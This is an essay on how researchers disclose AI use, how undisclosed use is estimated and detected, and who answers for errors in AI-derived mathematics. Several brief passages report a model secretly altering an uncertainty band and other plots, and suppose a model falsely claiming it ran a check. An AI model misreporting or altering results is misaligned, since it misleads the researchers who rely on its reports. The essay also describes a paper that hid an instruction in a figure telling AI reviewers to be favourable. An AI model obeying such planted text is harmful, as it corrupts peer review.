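Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) give a good example of disclosure in *The unintended consequences of large language models*, which presents a mathematical model of how AI changes the way scientists divide their time. They state that they wrote all the proofs themselves. Two of them, identified by initials, asked Gemini 3.1 and ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5 for ideas on how to prove the results. A third used Claude Fable 5 to check the proofs for consistency and mistakes, and the fourth used no language models. They also describe how they used AI for figures, formatting and literature searches.

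This is far better than most of the statements that Tian and Narayanan classified. It names the models, the people and the tasks, and it separates help with finding a proof from help with checking one. But it gives less detail about the mathematics than the clock statement does. Duede and colleagues don't identify the propositions for which a model suggested the strategy, or say what the check with Claude covered and found.

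That last detail would have been useful. In the model, u(t) is the share of a project's possible value that a scientist obtains by working on it for a time t. The appendix assumes that u is zero until some required time a, that it rises ever more slowly after that, and that it is continuously differentiable, meaning that its slope never jumps. If a is greater than zero, no function can satisfy all three conditions, because the slope would have to be zero at a and positive afterwards, yet only ever decrease. Letting the slope jump at a would fix this, and the paper's conclusions would probably still hold. But the error is in the assumptions, and readers can't tell whether Claude was asked to check those or only the steps that follow from them.

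## Whether authors disclose, and why many do not

Disclosures of AI use as detailed as the clock paper's are rare, and in many journals disclosures of any kind are rare. The fullest evidence comes from computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) compares what conferences ask for, what researchers want to know and what authors write.

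A review of 65 leading conferences found that 35 had disclosure policies. In theoretical computer science, where papers consist largely of proofs, only three of seven conferences had one. Most of the 35 policies borrow closely from those of four professional societies, which have made only minor changes to their rules since 2023. None of the societies specifies what details a disclosure statement should include.

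### What readers want to know and what authors tell them

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). Respondents rated disclosure most necessary for generating synthetic data, followed by developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when human authors did most of it and checked the output closely.

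The survey's list of tasks doesn't include deriving an equation or proving a theorem. The closest task is developing theoretical models, so respondents would probably want authors to disclose a machine-made derivation. But only 12 respondents worked in theory, and 70 had at most three years of research experience, so the survey is a weak guide to what an experienced theorist would expect.

Mohapatra and Pruthi had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract and classify 13,867 disclosure statements. These came from 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Gemini's classifications of tasks agreed well but not perfectly with those of human readers.

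| Task | How necessary disclosure is (1–5) | Share of ICLR statements that mention it | Share of EMNLP statements that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclose the uses of AI that readers care about least. This doesn't prove that they hide the others, since many more people use AI to polish a paragraph than to generate a dataset. But the table shows that readers can learn very little about the research itself even when the disclosure rate is high.

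Most of the survey's respondents (71%) also wanted authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, yet 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones didn't do so. The format may explain part of the difference between the conferences, because EMNLP authors could answer in a checklist and 91% of their statements were a sentence or two long. The omission matters less than it seems, because accepting responsibility doesn't show that anyone checked the work. About half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. Respondents considered this the least necessary detail, but a referee of a theoretical paper would surely like to know that AI wasn't used in the proofs.

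Readers can learn little from a disclosure statement that authors have copied. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. It said that a language model had only improved the writing and played no part in the ideas, methods or analysis. An AI-text detector classified the statement as AI-generated.

### Why the rates range from 0.1% to 64%

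Journals have much lower disclosure rates than these conferences. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) counted declarations at the BMJ Group, a medical publisher, and *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) counted them at the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) searched articles published in one JAMA Network journal. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched papers from leading journals in many fields.

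| Papers | What counted as disclosure | Share that disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | Any AI use, in a compulsory declaration | 5.7% |
| 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | Any AI use to create or edit the manuscript, in a compulsory declaration | 2.7% |
| 7,251 articles published in JAMA Network Open, January 2022 to March 2025 | Help with writing, in the acknowledgements | 0.2% |
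| 75,172 papers published since 2023 | Help with writing, in the methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% (76 papers) |

The second and third rows partly concern the same journal. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to JAMA Network Open, yet Wolfrath and colleagues found only 15 published articles that disclosed AI help with writing. They searched for the names of particular models, left out disclosures that concerned only code or figures, and included articles from before ChatGPT existed. Some authors may also have declared their AI use to the journal without mentioning it in the article.

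He and Bu's 0.1% is an average over a period when the rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. They also looked only in the methods and acknowledgements, while some journals ask for disclosure elsewhere, such as in the cover letter. And they might not have counted an author who disclosed using a model to derive an equation but had not used it for writing.

The 64% at ICLR is high by comparison, partly because it includes statements in which authors said they had not used AI, although it leaves out remarks within methods sections. ICLR also asked authors for a separate disclosure section, and people who study language models may be less embarrassed to admit using one.

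Measuring authors' honesty would require knowing who used AI, which these figures don't show. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50–76% of researchers said they used AI. Those surveys cover researchers' work in general, and a researcher who uses AI may not use it for every paper. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many authors did not disclose their use. Of the 1,431 submissions that disclosed AI use, 87% mentioned improving the writing, and only 15 submissions mentioned code.

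### Estimating undisclosed use from word counts

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves" and "potential". *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses 379 such words to estimate how many papers contain text that a model wrote or edited.

Let β be the share of papers with such text. Let h be the share of human-written papers that contain a given marker word, and m the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers that contain the word is then

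q = (1 − β)h + βm

which gives

β = (q − h)/(m − h)

Researchers can count q directly and estimate h by extending the trend from the years before ChatGPT. They don't know m, but it can't be greater than 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. At least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts therefore contained AI-assisted text.

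A single word gives a weak limit because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a large set. Nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain one, so m is close to 1 and the lower limit is close to the true share. For full papers, they estimated a share of 89% in December 2025, with a standard error of three percentage points. The method was accurate to within two percentage points on simulated data with a known share.

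The main weakness is h, which nobody can observe any more. The estimate is too high if people have picked up the models' vocabulary, and too low if authors delete the suspicious words. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, reports that several marker words changed in frequency as soon as researchers publicized them in spring 2024, because authors stopped using them. Gray estimates that models helped with more than 10% of papers in 2024. This is a cautious minimum because it counts only the surplus of papers with marker words. As a control, Gray also counted papers containing "red", "blue" or "yellow", and found almost no surplus. Holzwarth and colleagues put the share for biomedical papers that year at 52%.

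He and Bu used a related statistical method and estimated that only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use in early 2025 disclosed it. This estimate depends heavily on the method, and a method that detected more AI use would give a lower disclosure rate. Much of the use may also be light editing, which many researchers don't think they need to disclose.

### Text detectors and their errors

Word counts can be used to estimate the share of papers in a large collection that a model helped to write, but not to identify which ones. Detectors are designed to identify individual AI-assisted texts. Wolfrath and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Originality.AI, on the 7,251 articles from JAMA Network Open. It flagged 195 of them as more than 10% AI-generated, and only six of those disclosed help with writing.

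However, in the months before chatbots became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles, probably wrongly. If it wrongly flagged 1% of articles throughout the period, about 70 of the 195 would be false alarms. Errors at that rate can't explain the 11.3% it flagged in March 2025, but they make it very risky to accuse a single author. The detector flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed help with writing. It may have missed the other nine, or the model may have written less than 10% of their text.

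### Why a retyped derivation leaves no trace

Suppose the physicist asks Claude for the pendulum series, copies the steps into her notebook, and writes them up in her own words without disclosing that she used Claude.

A word count can't reveal what she did, because the marker words are matters of style and she chose every word in the paper herself. Her paper counts as human-written in the equation for q, so even a perfect estimate of β would leave it out. A detector has the same problem, because it also looks for patterns in the text.

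The formula doesn't show whether a model derived it, because the mathematics fixes its coefficients. The notation or the order of the steps might suggest a model, but an author can change both without affecting the result. Mistakes aren't good evidence either, since people also drop signs and factors.

A physicist who derived everything by hand and asked a model to polish the introduction could easily set off an AI-text detector. Better detectors would not solve this, because they would still measure who chose the words. To learn where the derivation came from, a reader would need the physicist's account or a record such as her chat history.

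### What disclosure does to readers' judgement

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, which suggest that people trust others less after they disclose AI use. Trust fell because the use seemed less legitimate, whether or not participants already suspected it. The experiments did not study how reviewers judge a derivation, though, and reviewers can examine the work itself.

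Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, came closer to that situation, but with AI reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement about AI use. Six AI models then wrote 23,652 reviews or ratings. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference, with average changes between −0.07 and +0.13 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

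Three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings, by 0.11 to 0.48 points on average, when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step. Even small drops can matter because many papers are close to the line between acceptance and rejection. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer chose the top 27.4% of papers. If a single accepted paper disclosed the use of an agent, its chance of rejection rose by 8 to 18 percentage points beyond what a second review alone would cause. All six models gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything.

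The models lowered their ratings without checking the code or data, so they penalized the disclosure and not any fault in the work, though a reviewer might reasonably trust an agent's experiments less. Leysen and colleagues tested only one main wording for each level of AI use, and none of the statements said that a model had derived a formula. They know of no experiment that tests whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, which is probably the most important gap in this research.

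In other experiments, disclosing AI use brought no penalty, or even a benefit. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed machine-learning experts three versions of an abstract: one written by people, one written by a model and one edited by a model. Leysen and colleagues report that experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. Knowing the origin seems to have removed a suspicion that experts otherwise had of every version. However, Mohapatra and Pruthi note that the fully machine-written abstracts still scored lowest on quality and trust. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, also found that readers didn't distrust AI-written text when they knew AI had written it.

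In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) told some of the people revising an abstract that AI had written it, but did not tell the reviewers. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the abstracts from the informed revisers and 70.6% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and if it is real, it probably comes from more careful editing. People sometimes cite this experiment in the debate over disclosure, but it doesn't show how reviewers react when authors disclose AI use.

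The amount of detail may also matter. Journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* said that vague statements worried them and detailed ones built trust. An author who writes only "we used AI to assist with calculations" may therefore raise concerns without earning trust.

### Why authors stay silent

In *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026), Staiman writes that fear is the main reason the researchers he trains give for not disclosing. A paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. Other reasons he lists are unclear rules, extra work, the belief that nobody checks, and AI built into software, which authors barely notice using. He also reports a surge in requests for his company to remove signs of AI from texts. He didn't conduct a formal survey, but other evidence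 supports much of what he says. People interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a project on a disclosure tool, described disclosure as an honour system. Some preferred to "keep it high level" because they worried about what readers would think.

Some authors don't believe they are hiding anything. A survey of 777 researchers, cited by Mohapatra and Pruthi, suggests that people don't disclose AI use because they consider their own use appropriate or because AI use has become normal. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use if he could have done the task himself. By that rule, a physicist who knows how to expand an integral would never disclose that a model had done it for her. This is a poor rule for derivations, because her ability to find an error doesn't help readers if she never checked the result.

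Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, writes that journals rarely explain how they evaluate disclosures. Authors may fear a lower score whether they admit that a model polished their English or submit awkward English without such help.

Authors have the least incentive to disclose the uses of AI that readers most need to know about. Suppose that disclosure harms an author by an amount c, through harsher reviews, and that silence harms her by s if someone discovers it, which happens with probability p. A self-interested author will disclose only if ps is greater than c. For an AI-generated derivation that the author has retyped, p is close to zero. If p were one in a thousand, s would have to be more than a thousand times c. Harsher sanctions alone are therefore unlikely to make authors disclose such use.

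Nondisclosure can also spread. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) compares this to adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if readers distrust every paper that discloses AI use, authors who checked the output carefully have good reason not to disclose it either. Then only careless or unusually honest authors disclose, and readers can't infer anything from the absence of a disclosure.

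This argument depends on a real penalty for disclosure, and the evidence for one is mixed. Leysen and colleagues found no penalty for disclosing ordinary assistance, at least from AI reviewers. But authors act on the penalty they expect, and most cannot know how a particular reviewer will react.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to require a statement in every paper. Leysen and colleagues point out that if every author disclosed and lost the same number of points, the ranking of papers would stay the same. ICLR made a section on AI use compulsory for 2027. In a random sample of 160 submissions, nobody claimed to have used no AI, and 98 reported more than help with the text, such as coding, analysis or experiments run by an agent. A year earlier, only 16% of ICLR statements mentioned code. Researchers also used AI more in 2026 than in 2025, so the new rule can't explain the whole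 difference. The BMJ Group's declaration was compulsory too, but the disclosure rate was only 5.7%. A requirement probably works better in a field where most people already admit to using AI.

Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend sorting tasks by how necessary readers think disclosure is. Disclosure would be mandatory for developing theory, proposing hypotheses and generating synthetic data, recommended for code, and optional for polishing. They also propose a template, which ICLR's 2027 template closely resembles. A template reminds authors what to include, but it also makes statements easier to copy, and the 95 identical statements show that some authors will copy them. A template should at least include blanks that only someone who knows the paper can fill, such as equation numbers.

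Another approach is to require less disclosure. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that authors should decide whether to disclose help with writing. This would remove many of the statements that readers find least useful, and might make the remaining ones easier to notice. Staiman wants journals to state clearly that AI use is not a reason for rejection, and to reward openness with badges like those for open data. His ideas are sensible and easy to adopt, but he offers no test of whether they work. He also advises against buying detectors, which would be useless for derivations anyway.

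Journals could also hide the statement from reviewers. Leysen and colleagues suggest this for AI reviewers, and Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest masking disclosures of language help, which may reveal that the authors are not native English speakers. Reviewers lose almost nothing when the hidden statement covers only polishing or translation, but when it covers a derivation, they lose information that helps them decide which equation to check. A journal could instead ask reviewers for a first rating without the statement, then show them the statement and ask them to check the equations it lists.

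## Who answers for an error: authorship rules, duties and sanctions

Even a referee who knows which equation to check may miss the mistake in it. If a reader finds it after publication, someone has to reply, correct the paper and perhaps accept a penalty. The bodies that set the rules agree that a person must take this responsibility, but they are much less clear about what that person has to do before publishing a formula that a model derived.

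### The rules in force

Many publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and disputes. EDP Sciences, which publishes physics and mathematics journals, has adopted COPE's position on AI. Medical journals take guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, and individual publishers adapt its wording, as in Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is unusually influential in computer science, where 21 of the 65 conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi reviewed cite or quote its policy. John Benjamins, a publisher best known for linguistics, has one of the newest policies, *AI Policy* (2026), which it last updated on 26 November.

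| | AI as author | What authors must disclose | Code or equations named | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | No | Significant use of text-generating AI | Neither | Each author takes full responsibility for all contents |
| COPE | No | Use in writing, in making images, and in collecting or analysing data | Neither | Authors are responsible for the work |
| ICMJE wording, as adapted by Longwoods | No | Whether and how they used AI, in the paper and the cover letter | Neither | Humans are responsible for the submitted material |
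| ACM | No | All use of AI to create content | Code | No specific check |
| John Benjamins | No | Most uses beyond correcting grammar and formatting references | Code | Thorough quality control, which authors must declare |

None of these wordings mentions an equation or a proof. Under COPE's wording, the physicist with the clock paper could honestly wonder whether she has anything to disclose, because the pendulum formula is neither an image nor an analysis of data, and she may have written all the surrounding text herself. ACM tells authors to disclose whenever they are unsure. ICLR's list is clearer, since it names mathematical claims and proofs. Two other large computing societies, AAAI and IEEE, require authors to disclose any use but give little guidance on when and where.

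Most of these bodies make authors responsible for the accuracy of their work but let them decide how to check it. The JAMA Network did the same when it revised its policy in August. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), authors must answer for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether AI or a person produced it. John Benjamins goes a step further with a model statement in which authors declare that they "performed thorough quality control", but this wording would fit almost any paper. These policies make a physicist responsible for a wrong coefficient without specifying how thoroughly she must check for one.

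### Why an AI system can't be an author

COPE argues mainly that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. COPE adds that a tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. The legal point is sound but minor, because a human co-author can handle the paperwork. Whether the first argument should exclude a model depends on what taking responsibility for a formula requires of an author.

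Readers can ask the physicist to explain her derivation. If they find a mistake, she can trace it and publish a correction. If she was careless, she may lose her reputation or her next grant. A model can already do part of this. Claude would probably explain the pendulum series more patiently than the physicist would, and it found several of its own errors once Schwartz challenged it. However, a model in a new session has no memory of the derivation unless someone supplies the record, and its explanation may be a new justification unrelated to why it wrote the line. It also has nothing to lose. If arXiv suspended Claude for a year, only the researchers who use it would suffer.

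So the argument works well against listing a model as a paper's only author, but less well against listing it as one of several. Journals publish papers by people who died before publication, and nobody objects, because the surviving authors can answer for the work. A defender of the rule could reply that the dead author was answerable while doing the work, which a model never is. That seems right, but another, more practical reason for the rule is that human authors could blame a model listed alongside them.

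The argument also has no bearing on credit. A model may have done most of the work on a paper even though it can't be held responsible for the paper's errors, and a reader may need to know both facts.

### Schwartz's acknowledgement

Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author of his C-parameter paper, but arXiv's policy forbids it. He accepted that the policy had a good reason and wrote an acknowledgement instead, stating that he conceived and directed the project, guided the AI assistants and validated the calculations. He writes that Claude "performed all calculations", including the factorization theorem, the simulations and the figures, and prepared the manuscript. He ends by stating that he is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper".

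This is much more candid than the acknowledgements in Hsu's paper. Readers know that a model did the algebra and whom to contact about it. But "validated" could mean anything from a quick look to a full rederivation, and whatever Schwartz did failed to catch the two slips in the paper's most elementary passage.

The credit isn't quite accurate either. GPT solved the hardest integral, which was part of the soft radiation calculation. But the acknowledgement, as Schwartz quotes it in his essay, credits that calculation to Claude and doesn't name GPT. A graduate student left out this way might have complained, but a model won't, so only the human author is likely to notice when the credit is wrong.

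Schwartz points out that human authorship is not strict in practice. Graduate students appear on papers they can't fully understand, and everyone knows the supervisor is at fault if something is wrong. This is a fair criticism of the claim that every listed author can answer for the whole paper. Still, a student can explain her own part, and in a few years she will be able to answer for much more.

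### A paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the code-sharing site GitHub under the byline "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is about operators on Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. An operator turns each vector into another in a linear way, and it is bounded if it can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace that contains only zero. Claude constructed a bounded operator that has no such subspace.

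Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) summarizes the paper's closing note on who did what. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Researchers at Anthropic then read and confirmed the argument, and improved the text with Claude. The paper also acknowledges a debt to an October result from OpenAI containing a construction that Claude had read nine days before it found the proof.

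arXiv would not have accepted this byline. Yet the paper gives readers better grounds for belief than most papers with human authors do, because it came with a Lean proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt that proof from the source files and ran it through three separate checking programs. They also compared the formal statement with the original problem and found that it matched. As a control, they removed the requirement that the subspaces be closed, which makes the claim false, and the proof no longer compiled. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has written an explanation of the construction for human readers. Nobody has to take Claude's word for the theorem, or Anthropic's.

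Lean's check doesn't cover the paper's five pages of prose. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine has checked whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and a separate document lists differences. In the paper, the operator is a limit "in norm" of simpler operators, meaning that a single bound on the error works for all vectors of length 1. The Lean version uses a weaker kind of limit, in which the error shrinks for each vector separately. One estimate also differs by a factor of two. Neither difference puts the theorem in doubt, since Lean has confirmed that such an operator exists. But a mathematician who used the paper's estimate in another proof would be relying on the people who read the paper, and the byline doesn't name them.

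The same problem provides a good example of researchers answering for an error. In January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer at a congress in Santiago de Compostela. Within days, someone found a gap in the proof that Gallardo and Cowen couldn't close. They withdrew the paper and promised to make no further announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. In 2016 they published what remained, without claiming to have solved the problem. A company can withdraw a paper just as quickly and promise to behave differently, but Claude would not be the one making that promise.

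Models can at least request checks of their work. After Claude raised the proven share of zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, it had other copies of itself review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It then offered to write a paper and, according to Anthropic, recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. The recommendation was sensible but depended on people acting on it, and two of the company's mathematicians examined the work.

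### What an author has to check

Suppose the clock paper has three authors: a student who got the pendulum series from Claude, her supervisor, who suggested the project, and a statistician who analysed the timings. Later a reader finds that the coefficient of θ₀⁴ is wrong. Whether any of them failed in a duty depends on what they were required to do.

If the standard were that every author must read every step, the student could have met it in an afternoon. The supervisor could have too for one short series, but not for a long derivation from each of several students. The statistician may not know the physics well enough to read the steps usefully, in which case she would have to leave the paper or certify something she can't judge. Many coauthors on interdisciplinary papers would face the same choice. Reading also isn't very reliable, as Schwartz found.

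A second possible standard requires the authors to run adequate checks, meaning checks that would probably have failed if the formula were wrong. For the pendulum series, a numerical comparison at 1 radian is adequate, but one at 0.1 radian alone isn't. Under this standard, the authors can divide the work. The student runs the comparison, and the supervisor asks which angles she used and whether a wrong coefficient would have shown up. The statistician doesn't have to follow the physics, but she should know who checked the formula and how. If the student never ran a test and the supervisor never asked, both failed in their duty.

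The least demanding standard is to vouch for the result. All three authors can do this by signing a form, the statistician as easily as the student. Vouching still has some value, because readers then know who will be held responsible for a mistake, and that person has a reason to look for one. But it hardly helps if that person doesn't know how to look.

Adequate checks seem to be the best minimum requirement, provided that at least one named author understands the claim well enough to choose them. That condition matters most when the result is an argument rather than a number. For example, checking the equations could not reveal the flaw in Hsu's criterion. Someone has to work through the reasoning behind such a claim or try it on cases with known answers. A good numerical test is enough for a coefficient in a series, and it would be odd to require three people to read the algebra as well.

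### Answering for what one can't follow

A critic could object that nobody can answer for work they can't follow. On this view, a physicist who publishes a derivation beyond her understanding is like someone who signs a contract in a language she can't read. She is bound by it, but others can't infer from her signature whether the terms are sensible.

Some papers in experimental particle physics have thousands of authors, none of whom could alone rederive the results, calibrate the detector and check the software. Each author relies on colleagues who did the other parts and on the collaboration's internal review. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible for a paper, but its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that it would not suspend thousands of people over one offending submission. He said arXiv would leave the collaboration to identify the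 member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main penalty, although arXiv might also suspend that person.

The reply works only as far as the comparison does. In a well-run collaboration, somebody understands each part and can answer questions about the detector, for example. No one can do the same for a formula that a model derived and nobody checked. The statistician and the supervisor may rely on the student, but she has to have checked the work herself. She could have rederived the series, tested it, or proved it in Lean and compared the formal statement with the one in the paper. Any of these would give her colleagues a reason to trust her that doesn't depend on trusting Claude.

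### Honest error, negligence and recklessness

Most mistakes in papers are not misconduct. The US government defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and it excludes honest error. Recklessness means going ahead with indifference to a known risk. Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is not misconduct under this definition, although a journal can still retract the paper and a university can discipline the author. Rules elsewhere differ in detail. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which applies to research funded by the European Union, also lists hiding the use of AI as an unacceptable practice. ICMJE revised its guidance on misconduct in January, in the same update that added the section on AI.

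If the student tested the series at several large angles but missed a small mistake in a later term, she made an honest error. If she copied the formula into the paper without testing it because it didn't occur to her that Claude could be wrong, she was negligent. If she knew that models make such mistakes, didn't know whether the formula contained one, and didn't care, she was reckless in the ordinary sense of the word.

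The boundary between the last two cases is moving in both directions. After several years of warnings about confident wrong answers, few researchers can say they didn't know the risk. But the newest models rarely fail on problems with known answers, so trusting one with a textbook expansion is far more reasonable than it used to be. It is much less reasonable to trust one with an unfamiliar research calculation.

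Even a reckless mistake may not be misconduct, because a wrong derivation is usually neither fabricated nor falsified. Nobody invented data, and the steps are on the page for others to check. The definition of misconduct fits better when a paper reports as a finding something that a model made up. Claude altered the uncertainty band in Schwartz's project, which would have been falsification if a person had done it knowingly. An author who published such a plot without looking could deny any intention to deceive, but she would find it harder to deny recklessness if she had already caught the model adjusting other plots.

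Statements about checking are the riskiest for an author. The student may sincerely believe the coefficient is right, but she can't sincerely write that she compared the formula with a numerical integration if she never did. If Claude told her it had made the comparison, and she reported this without opening the script, her statement is at best careless. A dishonest author therefore risks more with a specific disclosure than with a vague one, which is another reason for readers to prefer specific disclosures.

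### Penalties at arXiv

arXiv doesn't have to prove misconduct to act. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for any submission with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors hadn't checked a language model's output. 404 Media quotes his reasoning, which is that arXiv then can't trust anything in the paper. His examples were references that don't exist and remarks that the model had left in the text, such as an offer to make changes to a summary or a note that a table held illustrative data and needed the real numbers.

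Research Information gives the full penalty as a one-year ban, after which arXiv will take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Sigurðsson described a somewhat milder version in July. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some, depending on the reason for the suspension, will have to submit peer-reviewed work first. That restriction typically ends after three such papers. He presented the penalty as a way to enforce existing rules, not as a new rule.

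Joint responsibility makes the penalty severe for small groups. If the student pasted in an invented reference, the statistician could also lose access to arXiv, even though she never worked on that part. This applies the vouching standard strictly. People who never agreed to be authors are exempt. Sigurðsson calls adding someone without their knowledge major misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned.

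Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv uses a detection program and takes complaints from readers. Sigurðsson concedes that detection programs don't stay useful for long, because AI systems change and authors react to whatever arXiv does.

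The ban has a more basic limit for derivations, because all of Dietterich's examples are traces in the text that have no innocent explanation, and a wrong coefficient can have one. The ban may still catch some unchecked mathematics indirectly, since an author who doesn't read the references may not have read the algebra either. But it is unlikely to catch an author who proofreads the references and never looks at the equations.

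### Penalties at conferences and journals

Conferences have similar trouble finding evidence. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentions one that used watermarks to detect illicit AI use in hundreds of peer reviews. That method can expose a reviewer who gives a paper to a model and pastes in the reply, but it can't detect AI use in a retyped derivation. Publishers can also reject a paper for undisclosed use, as John Benjamins warns in its policy, but only if they find out about it.

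The best-known journal case began with such a trace. *Exploring new optical solutions for nonlinear Hamiltonian amplitude equation* (Tarla, Ali and Yusuf, 2023) presented solutions to a complicated equation in Physica Scripta in August 2023. *Journal forced to unpublish paper after authors are caught using ChatGPT* (Lee, 2023) reported that its third page contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT at the time. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for problems in published papers, noticed them. The authors admitted that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the article. Kim Eggleton, head of research integrity at the journal's publisher, IOP Publishing, called this "a breach of our ethical policies". The journal retracted the paper because the authors hadn't declared their use of the chatbot, according to Futurism.

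A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) pointed out the same two-word button label at the end of the introduction to a conference paper on six-legged robots.

The publisher's stated reason for the retraction was undeclared use of ChatGPT in drafting, not an error in the mathematics. Readers can't tell from the retraction whether the solutions satisfy the equation, but anyone can check by substituting them. If the authors had declared ChatGPT and published a wrong solution, that reason would not have applied, and the error might have stayed in the journal until a reader tried the substitution.

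## How an error passes review and reaches other papers

Until a reader tries that substitution, other papers can cite the wrong solution and build on it. Peer review stops some errors of this kind, but a referee with little time seldom redoes a derivation, and some referees hand the work to a model. At least one author has tried to exploit this practice. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction for any AI reviewer to be favourable, hidden in a figure in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The journal published the paper and later retracted it.

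Referees also miss errors that take a minute to find. According to Retraction Watch, an analysis of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers found that one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A wrong coefficient is much harder to spot than an invented reference, and an error in an argument can be even harder. Hsu's relativity criterion, for example, passed peer review at a respected physics journal.

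A gap in a proof can survive even a public correction. *KAPPA* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that use Lean to check proofs in statistics papers. Its tests include published results with publicly corrected proofs. In one case, the system found two more gaps that remain in the authors' corrected version. One of the proofs concludes that a quantity E(0) lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the theorem allows a parameter λ to equal 1, which makes E(0) equal 0. Both theorems are still true, but someone may reuse a step from such a proof in a setting where the exceptional case matters.

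### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted on GitHub 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of computing.

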